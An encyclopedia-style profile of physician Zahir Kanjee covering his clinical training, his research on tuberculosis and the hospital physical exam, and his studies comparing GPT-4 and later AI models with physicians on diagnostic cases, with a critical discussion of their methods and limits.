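# Zahir Kanjee: hospital physician, medical educator and researcher on AI diagnosis

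## Who is Zahir Kanjee, and what is his work as a doctor and teacher?

Zahir Kanjee is a medical educator and a hospital physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. Outside his hospital he is known mainly as the first author of a 2023 study in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, that tested the AI system GPT-4 on difficult diagnostic cases. He has since co-authored larger comparisons of AI models and physicians. His earlier publications deal with tuberculosis, blood clots, the stethoscope and the working lives of hospital doctors.

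GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written prompts. A doctor can type in a patient's history and test results and ask what might be wrong. A useful answer is often a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the illness, usually ranked by likelihood. For sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the list might include a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a collapsed lung and a panic attack.

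Doctors also draw up such lists as one stage of clinical reasoning, the process of gathering and weighing information to reach a diagnosis and choose what to do. Harvard Medical School's *Medical Education Grand Rounds* describes how doctors generate a differential, plan tests and treatment, and then seek evidence to support or revise their hypothesis. For example, a scan that shows clear lung arteries makes the clot less likely, while a blood test that shows damage to the heart muscle makes the heart attack more likely.

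### Training and posts

Kanjee is a hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in caring for hospital inpatients. A hospitalist typically meets patients on admission and hands them over to someone else at discharge, unlike a family doctor, who may know a patient for decades. On the ward, a hospitalist is usually the attending physician, the fully trained doctor who is responsible for the patients and supervises the trainees. Many of those trainees are residents, qualified doctors in specialty training. A clinician-educator is a doctor who treats patients and also makes teaching a main part of their academic career.

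According to Harvard Medical School's undated profile *Zahir Kanjee*, he earned his first degree in public and international affairs at Princeton and his medical degree at Yale. He then trained in internal medicine at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, as a Doris and Howard Hiatt Resident in Global Health Equity. The hospital's *Global Health Equity Residency Alumni* lists him in the class of 2015. The Hiatt programme combines hospital training with work in poor countries. The hospital's *Global Health Equity Residency Program Accomplishments* lists the programme's projects, including cancer treatment protocols for rural Rwanda and a training programme for doctors in Haiti.

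Kanjee also has a master's degree in public health from Harvard and held the Rabkin Fellowship in Medical Education at Beth Israel Deaconess. The degree was in clinical effectiveness, which teaches doctors the statistics and study design they need to judge whether treatments work. Harvard Medical School's *2014-2015 Rabkin Fellows Announced* describes the fellowship as dedicated time for Harvard faculty to build careers in medical education or academic administration. It lasts a year, and applicants in the 2021 round had to secure a fifth of their working time for it, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Rabkin Fellowship in Medical Education Request for Applications*.

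Kanjee is co-chief of the Robinson Firm at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In a teaching hospital, a firm is a standing group of senior doctors and trainees within a department, with its own chiefs. He also belongs to the hospital medicine group, which has more than 200 physicians and whose members lead most of the hospital's teaching programmes in internal medicine, according to the center's *Hospital Medicine Brochure* (2024).

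Kanjee is an assistant professor of medicine at Harvard, according to *Zahir Kanjee*, a copy of an older Harvard biography on the course-listing site Coursalytics. The page is undated but lists a book from 2019, so it probably dates from that year or later. He also teaches for the University of Global Health Equity in Rwanda. The university's *A Z Directory* lists him as an adjunct assistant professor, a part-time or affiliated post, with Harvard as his primary institution.

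### Tuberculosis in rural South Africa

One of Kanjee's global health studies dates from well before he finished residency. *Tuberculosis infection control in a high drug-resistance setting in rural South Africa* (Kanjee, Amico and colleagues, 2012) surveyed staff at two rural hospitals where drug-resistant tuberculosis was common. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so a hospital with poor precautions can infect its own patients and staff. The paper gives only the initial Z., but Rankless' *Zahir Kanjee*, a citation profile, lists three of the tuberculosis researchers among his co-authors, along with Adam Rodman, the Boston colleague who later studied GPT-4 with him.

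The team collected 198 anonymous questionnaires between June and August 2010. The questions followed a model of behaviour in which people take a precaution when they know what to do (information), want to do it (motivation) and are able to (behavioural skills). The staff did well on knowledge and were mostly positive about the precautions, although 22.8% did not think infection control worthwhile. They were less consistent in practice. In high-risk areas, 54.3% said they always wore respirators, 63.0% said they always taught patients to cover their coughs and 67.4% said they always ensured natural ventilation.

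Motivation and skills correlated with following most of these practices, but information did not, which casts doubt on more lectures about how tuberculosis spreads as a remedy. Social support looked more promising because it correlated with all three habits. However, staff reported their own conduct at a single point in time, so the correlations can't show whether motivation leads people to wear respirators or wearing respirators leads people to believe in them.

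### Evidence-based medicine

Kanjee has co-edited two books on evidence-based medicine, the practice of making clinical decisions using the best available research together with the doctor's judgement and the patient's wishes. Wolters Kluwer published *Internal Medicine Evidence: The Practice-Changing Studies* in 2017 and *Cases in Hospital Medicine: An Evidence-Based Approach* in 2019. He has disclosed royalties from book editing, honoraria for teaching, and payment for serving on an advisory board for medical education products unrelated to AI.

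He is also a deputy editor of the *Journal of Hospital Medicine* and an assistant editor of "Beyond the Guidelines", a series in *Annals of Internal Medicine* about cases where official advice is of limited help. According to the American College of Physicians' *Annals Beyond the Guidelines*, each instalment presents a real patient for whom the best course is unclear because of a gap in the evidence. The case is presented at grand rounds, the regular teaching conference at Beth Israel Deaconess. After a review of the research, experts discuss the patient and take questions from the audience.

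The first case shows why a clear guideline may not settle what a doctor should do for a particular patient. The college, which publishes the journal, explained in *Annals of Internal Medicine announces new multimedia educational series* that official advice at the time recommended yearly lung cancer scans for people aged 55 to 80 who smoked or had quit within 15 years. The patient, Ms. D, was a 60-year-old former smoker with several illnesses, some of them very serious. A scan that found an early cancer would help her only if she was well enough to undergo treatment and live long enough to benefit.

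Kanjee has both edited and written for the series. *Should You Treat This Acutely Ill Medical Inpatient With Venous Thromboembolism Chemoprophylaxis?*, by Kanjee, Bauer and colleagues, is about whether to give a newly admitted patient drugs to prevent blood clots, a decision hospitalists face constantly. Illness and bed rest make clots more likely, but the drugs make bleeding more likely, so the decision depends on the patient's risk of each.

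### The argument over the daily examination

Kanjee also says he is interested in physical diagnosis, the detection of disease by looking, listening and feeling. In a 2021 debate in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, he and Laura McNamara argued that hospitalists should routinely examine every patient every day. Adam Rodman and Shane Warnock, their colleagues at Beth Israel Deaconess, argued against it.

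In *Routine Daily Physical Exams in Hospitalized Patients Are a Waste of Time*, Rodman and Warnock (2021) argued against brief stethoscope exams of patients with no symptoms in the chest or abdomen. Listening to the lungs of a patient admitted with cellulitis of the leg, a skin infection, is a screening test, they argued, and decades of research on outpatients show that very few screening examinations are effective. They accepted examining patients for a reason. Someone with worsening heart failure, they wrote, needs a daily check of the neck veins, the heart sounds and any swelling, because the findings guide treatment.

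Rodman and Warnock also argued that a rote examination can lead to harm. A doctor who feels a prominent aorta may order a scan, which may turn up something incidental and lead to a procedure that can have complications. The examination also takes time that could go to conversation, when medical residents already spend less than a tenth of their day at the bedside. They answered the claim that the examination is a sacred ritual by pointing out that it arose in the nineteenth century as a diagnostic tool, long after doctors and patients had begun to form relationships. They recommended an older ritual, in which the doctor sits down, holds the patient's hand and talks.

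McNamara and Kanjee (2021) used the same leg infection in *Counterpoint* and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose the patient has undiagnosed heart failure and begins to retain fluid in hospital. A doctor who listens to the lungs each morning may hear faint crackles at the bases a day or two before the patient feels breathless or a nurse records low oxygen. In another of their cases, a patient develops a drooping face and a weak left arm at ten in the morning. Some stroke treatments can be given only within a limited time after the patient was last known to be well. If the hospitalist did a basic neurological check on the morning round, that time was only a few hours ago, and more treatments are still available.

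McNamara and Kanjee argued more generally that on the first or second day in hospital, the correct disease may not be among the diagnoses a doctor is considering, and a doctor cannot search for what has not come to mind. They reported that they had more than once found a new rash or other sign on the third or fourth day that pointed to the right diagnosis. They also argued that a doctor must feel hundreds of normal abdomens to pick out the rare hidden mass, and can then check the bedside impression against specialists' opinions and later scans. They thought daily contact would also strengthen patients' trust and protect doctors from burnout.

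In their *Rebuttal* (2021), Rodman and Warnock conceded that most hospital patients might well benefit from some sort of daily examination. They agreed that a doctor should check the lungs of a patient with cellulitis who is receiving intravenous fluids, since the fluids can overload the body, but noted that this doctor is listening for something specific. They doubted the argument from practice because hospitalists already perform the quick examination often enough, and knowing which manoeuvres a given patient needs is the harder skill. They thought that walking with a patient or testing for delirium would probably reveal more than listening with the stethoscope again. They rejected the claim about burnout outright because it lacked any evidence.

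By this point the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagreed about whether to examine a patient with no particular question in mind. McNamara and Kanjee have the better argument in principle, since an examination designed to test a suspicion is a poor way to find a disease that nobody suspects. Their evidence is weaker than their argument. It consists of their own experience and reports that inadequate examinations lead to errors, but those reports do not establish that a routine daily examination would have prevented the errors. Rodman and Warnock had hardly any better evidence. They acknowledged that little research exists on inpatients, and they reasoned from outpatient check-ups, where people are much less ill and new complications are much rarer.

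The four repeated the debate online that November, and the Society of Hospital Medicine's *The Routine Daily Physical Exam* (2021) recorded the exchange. Kanjee cited research in which patients expected an examination and thought more highly of doctors who examined them more fully. He noted that the finding came from outpatients, so he was using evidence from outpatients to support an argument about hospital patients, much as his opponents had done.

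### Colleagues and working hours

Two shorter pieces from the same year concern how hospitals organise doctors. Kanjee and Bilello (2021), in *Leadership & Professional Development*, wrote about specialty silos, the tendency of hospital departments to keep to themselves. Leslie Bilello is an emergency physician, and their main example involves both authors' specialties. A hospitalist is on the phone to a patient's family and answers late when the emergency department pages about a new admission. The emergency doctor, with many sick patients waiting, attributes the delay to disrespect. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, which means blaming a person's character for what their circumstances explain. Kanjee and Bilello proposed modest remedies. They suggested that doctors get to know colleagues in other specialties, think of themselves as healthcare workers first, and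 share projects, data and teaching conferences. The article originally used the word "tribalism" instead of "silos". After readers told them that the term was derogatory to Indigenous Americans and others, the authors apologised, retracted the article and published a reworded version.

The other piece, an editorial titled *Measuring Trainee Duty Hours* (Kanjee and Huang, 2021), also concerned how doctors spend their time. American residency programmes must limit and track trainees' hours, and mostly rely on trainees' own reports. The editorial assessed a study by Soleimani and colleagues that used time stamps in electronic health records to estimate the hours of 203 trainees over 14,610 days. When only work in hospital was counted, between 3% and 13% of trainees exceeded the limit of 80 hours a week. Including record-keeping from home, which added about an hour a day, raised the range to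 between 10% and 21%.

Kanjee and Grace Huang, his co-author at Beth Israel Deaconess, thought the method was rigorous, could be used more widely, and was likely to spare trainees some paperwork. But they thought it probably undercounted trainees' work. The algorithm classed reading a patient's record at home as private study if the trainee didn't write a note or place an order, even though such reading directly serves the patient's care. It could also miss time spent with patients after the evening handover. They worried more that such a system measures clinical work by time at the computer, and they asked whether physicians now contributed more at the keyboard than at the bedside.

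## How did the 2023 GPT-4 study come about, and what did it find?

Kanjee and Rodman took opposite sides in the 2021 debate over the daily examination. Two years later, they worked with Byron Crowe, another internal medicine physician at Beth Israel Deaconess, to test GPT-4 on 70 difficult published cases. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) reported in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* that the model's first diagnosis was correct in 39% of the cases, and that its list included the correct diagnosis in 64%.

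### How the study began

Most of what is known about the study's origin comes from Rodman, an internist (a specialist in adult medicine) and historian of medicine. In 2023 he co-directed iMED, an education initiative at the hospital. When the paper appeared, he said that the team had wanted to know whether a model like GPT-4 could "think" like a doctor. The study had no separate funding and needed little beyond access to GPT-4, a set of published cases and time to score the answers.

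Rodman (2024) said in *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?* that until late 2022 he doubted AI would soon play a significant part in clinical reasoning. He had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and was struck by its poetry but saw nothing in it that could help with diagnosis. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn, he tried it on clinical cases. It often made up information and couldn't take in enough text at once to be useful to a doctor.

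GPT-4 changed Rodman's mind in March 2023. He gave it a complex case and noticed no obvious fabrications. He then gave it a summary, with identifying details removed, of one of his own patients whom he had at first misdiagnosed, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first and Rodman's original mistake second. He wondered how the patient's care would have changed if he had had the tool six months earlier. A summary of a podcast interview with him (Rodman, Beam and Manrai, 2024) also mentions his surprise at how well such models reasoned about diagnoses.

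Rodman did not want to rely on a single anecdote, so he adapted a method from the 1950s and ran an experiment. He tells this story in a first-person essay that mentions neither Kanjee nor Crowe, so it does not show how they joined the project or who designed the test. According to the paper, Kanjee and Rodman decided which cases were unsuitable, and Kanjee and Crowe scored the model's answers.

All three were hospital doctors, and two have since taken posts in AI. Rodman directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess's Shapiro Center for Education and Research, according to WNYC's *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice*. By April 2026 Crowe was chief medical officer of Doctronic, a medical AI company, according to a podcast listing from NEJM AI.

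### A test from the 1950s

The 70 cases were clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for teaching. Each CPC presents a patient's history, examination and test results, then an expert's reasoning towards a diagnosis, and finally the true diagnosis established by pathologists. According to Rodman's essay, Walter Cannon and Richard Cabot introduced the format at Harvard in the early twentieth century, adapting it from the teaching of law. Rodman thinks the format implied that diagnosis is mainly sorting data, so that enough well-organised information will lead to the answer.

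This idea appealed to people who hoped machines could diagnose. In the 1950s Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted worked through hundreds of CPCs, and in 1959 they published a paper in *Science* on the logic and probability behind medical diagnosis. They expected patients to give their histories on punch cards and a computer to print a list of diagnoses in order of probability. Each new test result would change the probabilities until the computer reached a final diagnosis. A later program, INTERNIST-I, was designed to solve CPCs by imitating one famous diagnostician, Jack Myers of the University of Pittsburgh.

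CPCs suit this purpose because each has a definite answer and most of the information comes as text. Researchers have also used them for so long that they can roughly compare a new program with older ones. But a CPC tests only one stage of a doctor's work, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen the tests.

### How the team ran the test

The team developed their prompt on the first seven CPCs of 2023. They left those cases out of the results, so they could not tune the wording to the cases they scored. In the finished prompt, they explained how a conference works and told GPT-4 to list possible diagnoses in order of probability.

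They then took the 80 cases that the journal had published from January 2021 to December 2022. They removed four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for a single chat. For each of the remaining 70, they copied the text up to the expert's response and pasted it in with the prompt. They started a new chat for each case so that GPT-4 could not draw on earlier ones.

Leaving out the six long cases probably made the model's results look slightly better. A doctor using the model on a record that long would have had to shorten it or split it up. If those six cases count as failures, the share of cases in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis falls from 64% to 59% (45 of 76).

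The team's main measure, chosen in advance, was whether the model's first diagnosis matched the final one. They also recorded whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list, along with the list's length and overall quality. Kanjee and Crowe scored every case independently, and Rodman settled their disagreements.

### What GPT-4 got right

GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct in 27 of the 70 cases (39%), and its list included the correct diagnosis in 45 (64%). The lists contained 9.0 diagnoses on average. When the correct one was present, its average position was 2.5. It came first in 27 of those 45 lists, so it must have come nearly fifth on average in the other 18, and a doctor would have had to take the lower entries seriously to benefit from them.

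With only 70 cases, chance could have moved these figures a good deal. The standard error for 45 out of 70 is √(0.643 × 0.357 ÷ 70), or about 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the true rate on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. The same calculation for the first diagnosis gives about 27% to 50%.

The team rated the quality of each list using the Bond score, which gives partial credit for near misses. The emergency physician William Bond and his colleagues had used it in 2012 to test older diagnosis programs. The scale has no value of 1, and the paper gives an example of each of the remaining values.

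| Score | Meaning | True diagnosis | GPT-4's first suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis is in the list | Brain inflammation due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | Something very close is in the list | *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | Something closely related might have helped | *Erysipelothrix* infection | Streptococcal skin infection |
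| 2 | Something related is there but would probably not help | Inflammation linked to amyloid in the brain's blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis |
| 0 | Nothing in the list is close | A form of dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease | Valley fever, a fungal infection |

In the *Listeria* case, bacteria had infected part of the patient's heart muscle. GPT-4's list included Lyme carditis, which is also a bacterial infection of the heart, so it scored 4 even though it did not include *Listeria*. In the *Erysipelothrix* case, the microbe was a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. GPT-4 suggested a skin infection with streptococcus and, further down, two infections that people catch from animals. It had the right kind of illness but the wrong microbe, and the list scored 3.

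The Bond score measures how closely the diagnoses resemble each other, not how well the patient would have fared. Doctors often treat serious Lyme carditis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which does not work against *Listeria*, but penicillin works against both streptococcus and *Erysipelothrix*. The list with the lower score might therefore have led to the better treatment.

The mean score was 4.2 and the median was 5. The median adds little, because any list with the exact diagnosis scores 5 and well over half the lists had it. The mean implies that the 25 lists without the correct diagnosis averaged about 2.8, close to the score of the streptococcus answer, so GPT-4 was usually in the right area even when it missed the diagnosis.

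Grading near misses is partly a matter of opinion, however. Kanjee and Crowe gave the same score in 46 of the 70 cases (66%), and Rodman decided the other 24. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.57, where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. The three researchers called this moderate. Checking whether a list contains the exact diagnosis is usually easier than grading a near miss, so the disagreement probably casts more doubt on the mean score of 4.2 than on the 64%.

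### Was GPT-4 better than older programs?

Kanjee and colleagues wrote that their result "compares favorably" with existing programs that generate differential diagnoses. They cited a 2022 study in which two such programs found the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of CPCs, and noted that it judged the quality of a list only by whether it was useful. GPT-4's 64% falls inside that range, so it had no clear lead on the paper's own figures.

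The earlier study's numbers also differ slightly from the ones in the *JAMA* paper. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (2022), Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues tested Isabel, a commercial program, and Memem7, which two of them had developed. On 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Memem7 found the expert diagnosis in 56% and Isabel in 68%. Two of the authors separately judged whether each list was helpful, and on that measure Memem7 scored 64% and Isabel 70%. The 58% figure does appear in the study, but apparently as the share of lists drawn up by two doctors that were judged helpful.

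The closest comparison is therefore between Isabel's 68% and GPT-4's 64%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Isabel had more human help, though. One of the researchers chose the search terms for each case, and the program accepted no more than ten symptoms. GPT-4 worked from the pasted text of the case and had to pick out the important findings itself, a task the older programs left to a person. This made it clearly more convenient to use.

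Kanjee and colleagues also compared GPT-4's mean Bond score of 4.2 with 3.8 for an earlier version of one of the programs. In *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) tested four programs on 20 cases, some from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and others from a self-assessment course for doctors. The two best, Isabel and DXplain, averaged 3.45 across all 20, so the 3.8 may refer to only some of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval for Isabel ran from 2.53 to 4.37, which includes GPT-4's score. The two studies also used different cases and different scorers.

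GPT-4 probably did about as well as the best specialised programs. That was remarkable in 2023 because those programs were built only to produce differential diagnoses, while GPT-4 was a general-purpose model.

### The limits of the test

The team did not test any physicians on the cases it gave GPT-4. Yet Rodman wrote in his 2024 essay that the study had found GPT-4 "far better than even the best human physicians". The team could have scored the experts who discuss each case in the journal, a demanding comparison, but reported no such scores. Fritz and colleagues did have two non-expert doctors try their 50 cases, and the pair found the correct diagnosis in 28%. This suggests that such cases are hard for ordinary doctors, but results from two non-experts on a different set of cases don't show how the best physicians would compare with GPT-4.

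GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the case articles or discussions of them, so the model could have recalled those diagnoses instead of working them out. The team chose recent cases to avoid this. However, most of the training data ended in September 2021 and the sample began in January 2021, so more than a third of the two-year period fell before the cutoff. The team did not report separate results for cases before and after the cutoff, which would have given some idea of how much this mattered.

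Another limitation was that some prompts lacked important diagnostic information. Kanjee and his coauthors thought this had led them to underestimate what GPT-4 could do.

What a CPC score means for patients is harder to judge. Editors choose these cases because they are difficult, and the prompt told GPT-4 what kind of exercise to expect. A program that readily suggests rare diseases could do well under those conditions but mislead a doctor on an ordinary ward, where the common explanation is usually right. Kanjee and his colleagues described CPCs as diagnostic puzzles. They called for studies of real patient encounters, once researchers had dealt with privacy, and for research into the biases and blind spots of models whose workings doctors cannot inspect. In Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), Rodman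 said that early studies had suggested AI could make diagnoses "if all the information was handed to it".

The 2023 result no longer reflects what AI can do. OpenAI's later model o1-preview scored higher on the same 70 cases, and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Ultra reached close to 85% accuracy, according to presentation slides from the National Academies. In December 2025, Manrai presented a system called Dr. CaBot to doctors at Lowell General Hospital and demonstrated it solving a CPC (Manrai, 2025, *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*).

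In Healio's *ChatGPT demonstrates greater clinical reasoning vs. physicians* (2024), Rodman pointed out that doctors do not spend their days solving "zebras", medical slang for rare diagnoses. Most of their thinking goes into sorting through conflicting information and weighing dangerous possibilities, such as a heart attack, against much more common ones, such as acid reflux. He wanted to know whether LLMs could do that kind of work too, which even a perfect score on CPCs would not show.

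## How have AI models compared with physicians in his later studies?

In the later studies Kanjee co-authored, AI models working alone usually outscored the physicians. The size of their lead depended heavily on which doctors took the test and what earned points.

### Reasoning on paper

Stephanie Cabral, then a resident at Beth Israel Deaconess, led the first of these studies, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), which addressed Rodman's question about ordinary diagnostic work. Kanjee was a co-author. Her team gave simulated cases to GPT-4, 21 attending physicians and 18 residents. The 20 cases involved common problems such as headache, cough and chest pain, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

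Each case had four stages. Participants first saw the patient's complaint and vital signs, then the answers to further questions, then the physical examination, and finally the test results. At every stage they wrote a differential diagnosis and justified it. Each doctor worked through one case, and GPT-4 worked through all 20.

The team's main measure was the R-IDEA score, a validated 10-point scale for how well a written assessment shows clinical reasoning. It covers the summary of the patient's problem, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. A doctor who explains why a fever and cough suggest pneumonia, and why a clot in the lung is less likely, would score well, while one who writes only "probably pneumonia" would score badly even if the patient has it. Educators also use the scale on real notes. In *Large Language Model–Based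 Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians applied it to residents' admission notes at two institutions.

GPT-4's median score was 10, compared with 9 for attendings and 8 for residents. But its reasoning was incorrect in 13.8% of its responses (roughly 11 of 80), which was about the same as the attendings' 12.5% (roughly 10 of 80) and higher than the residents' 2.8% (roughly 2 of 72).

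Rodman told Healio that GPT-4's errors were all minor. He also found its answers somewhat unfocused and at times too general, though it almost always picked out the relevant facts. GPT-4 was no better than the doctors at reaching the correct diagnosis. It was better at setting out its reasoning, but a busy doctor may reason well without writing it all down.

### A newer model on the 2023 cases

Kanjee was third of 25 authors on a much larger study in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The study mainly tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Unlike GPT-4, o1-preview works through a problem at length before it answers.

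Kanjee's best-documented role in the study was scoring. He and Rodman independently rated o1-preview's differential diagnoses on 143 CPCs and settled their disagreements by discussion, according to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Brodeur, Buckley, Manrai and Rodman conceived the study and conducted the analyses, and all the authors contributed to the interpretation and writing.

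The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the 143 cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. Kanjee and Rodman gave the same score in 84% of cases, compared with 66% for Kanjee and Crowe in 2023.

The 143 cases included the 70 from the GPT-4 study. On those 70, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. It scored higher than GPT-4 on 17 cases, lower on five and the same on the other 48. The GPT-4 answers were scored in 2023, when Crowe was the other main scorer, so a small part of the difference could reflect a change in how generously the doctors scored near misses.

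This time the team checked whether the model might have memorised the answers. The model found the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that chance could explain. However, those percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, of which the model got 25 right, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of 15 or 20 percentage points. The result makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, but memory may still have helped somewhat.

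Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview several sets of cases from earlier studies:

- On the 20 cases from Cabral's study, the model earned a perfect R-IDEA score for 78 of 80 responses. Attendings had managed 28 of 80 and residents 16 of 72.
- On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources.
- On six diagnostic cases that nobody had ever released publicly, it scored 97% against 74%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.055).
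- On five cases about estimating the probability of disease before and after a test, it did about as well as GPT-4, and both models' estimates varied much less than those of 553 clinicians.

The last set accounts for most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the study's comparison, so that figure is a poor guide to how many doctors attempted the harder diagnostic cases.

Cabral's cases also have a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider from the start. Although o1-preview earned near-perfect marks for written reasoning, at the first stage it named a median of 92% of these diagnoses, not significantly more than GPT-4, the attendings or the residents.

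### Second opinions on emergency patients

For the final experiment, the team randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency room at Beth Israel Deaconess. It used the text in their records at three points: triage, when staff first judge how urgent a case is; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. GPT-4o, o1 (the full version of o1-preview) and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses at each point.

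Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing which came from a person. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table shows how often each source's lists included the exact diagnosis or something very close (a Bond score of 4 or 5).

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
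| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the better of the two physicians with 42. By admission, its lead had shrunk to 62 against 60, and the differences were significant only at the first two stages. The model was most useful when the record contained the least information, which is also when missing a possible diagnosis can misdirect a patient's care.

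Two physicians are a small group to compare the model with, though, and neither was an emergency physician. At the second stage they differed by about 9 percentage points, almost as much as the better one differed from o1, so another doctor might well have matched the model. The scorers agreed on only 54% of the lists, but they didn't know the source of each list, so their disagreements should not have favoured the model.

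The team moderated its claims between preprint and publication. In the preprint, it reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". In *Science*, it dropped "superhuman" and wrote that LLMs had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". It also added the limitation that o1-preview had not clearly improved on earlier models in the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unreleased cases. In the published abstract, the team still wrote that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which is too strong because its lead over physicians on those two measures could be due to chance.

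### How far the results carry over to a hospital

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a collection of comments for journalists, several researchers generally praised the study but warned against reading too much into it. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that giving a second opinion from a record is not the same as making decisions about a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues had largely conceded this, calling the emergency room test a proof of concept because emergency doctors are often deciding where a patient should go and what to do immediately, not looking for the most accurate diagnosis. They asked for prospective trials, which would follow patients while doctors use the tool.

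Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a European health model, objected that the cases had been curated for teaching and consisted only of text. A model may well do better on teaching cases than in practice, because a doctor has already removed much of the irrelevant detail. The objection about curation applies to the published cases but much less to the emergency room test, which used records as staff had written them. But someone had still questioned and examined those patients and decided what to record.

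The restriction to text is harder to justify. It was fair in that the physicians and the models read the same records, but it deprived the physicians of what they would learn by looking at and listening to a patient. Kanjee had defended that kind of evidence in the debate over the daily examination.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know where o1 fails, for example whether it errs more often with elderly patients or people who do not speak English. It missed the diagnosis in 25 patients at triage, too few to show such a pattern with confidence.

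By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had also replaced o1 with newer models. This makes the exact scores out of date but does little to weaken the finding that a model can outscore physicians on these tasks. Brodeur and colleagues expected later models to do as well or better, and another study that Kanjee co-authored had already found this on CPCs.

### Generalists, experts and Dr. CaBot

*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), which Kanjee wrote with 22 others, turned the CPCs into a broader test called CPC-Bench. The team built its ten tasks from 1,021 of the journal's image quizzes and 7,102 cases published between 1923 and 2025. The tasks include giving a differential diagnosis, choosing the next test to order, interpreting images and finding the research behind a medical claim.

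Ten physicians marked up 20 cases each, dividing every patient's story into events and labelling findings as normal or abnormal. The researchers used this work to develop an automated system that marked up the remaining cases. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate whether a list contained the correct diagnosis, and its ratings matched earlier physician ratings 86% of the time.

OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 recent cases and among its top ten in 84%. In an earlier study of 302 clinicopathological conference cases, 20 internal medicine physicians who could search online ranked it first in 24% and included it in their top ten in 45%. The two sets of cases were not identical, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

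The model did not have the same advantage over the experts who discuss these cases in the journal. o3 reached the correct diagnosis in 87% of cases from the 2000s and 2010s, and the experts in 86%. The 2023 study lacked this comparison, and the result suggests that Rodman was premature in describing GPT-4 as far better than the best physicians. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, reached only 70% on the same cases. Some of these cases may have been in the models' training data, which would make o3's result against the experts look slightly too good.

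The models did worse without a written account of the case. Given only the images and tables, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 19% of cases and in its top ten in 40%. When asked to name the source of a medical claim from memory, it included the right article among ten suggestions only 32% of the time.

The team also built Dr. CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, to do the whole job of the expert in a CPC. CaBot runs on o3. Given a new case, it finds the two most similar cases in the archive and uses the experts' discussions of them as examples of style. It then searches a database of medical research up to 25 times and writes a reasoned differential diagnosis with citations. It can also produce slides and a spoken presentation that includes "um" and "uh".

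Five physicians compared CaBot's written discussions with those of the human experts, without being told which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%). Guessing would have given about half, so they evidently noticed a difference but tended to mistake the AI's text for the human's. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how well they would engage learners. In October 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a CaBot discussion in *Case 28-2025*, about a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen.

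### Weak early lists

*Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks*, an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, seems at first to contradict these results. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models and found that they did well on the final diagnosis but poorly on early differentials. According to M3 Global Research, a healthcare research company, the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon when several were still possible. Rao's team concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

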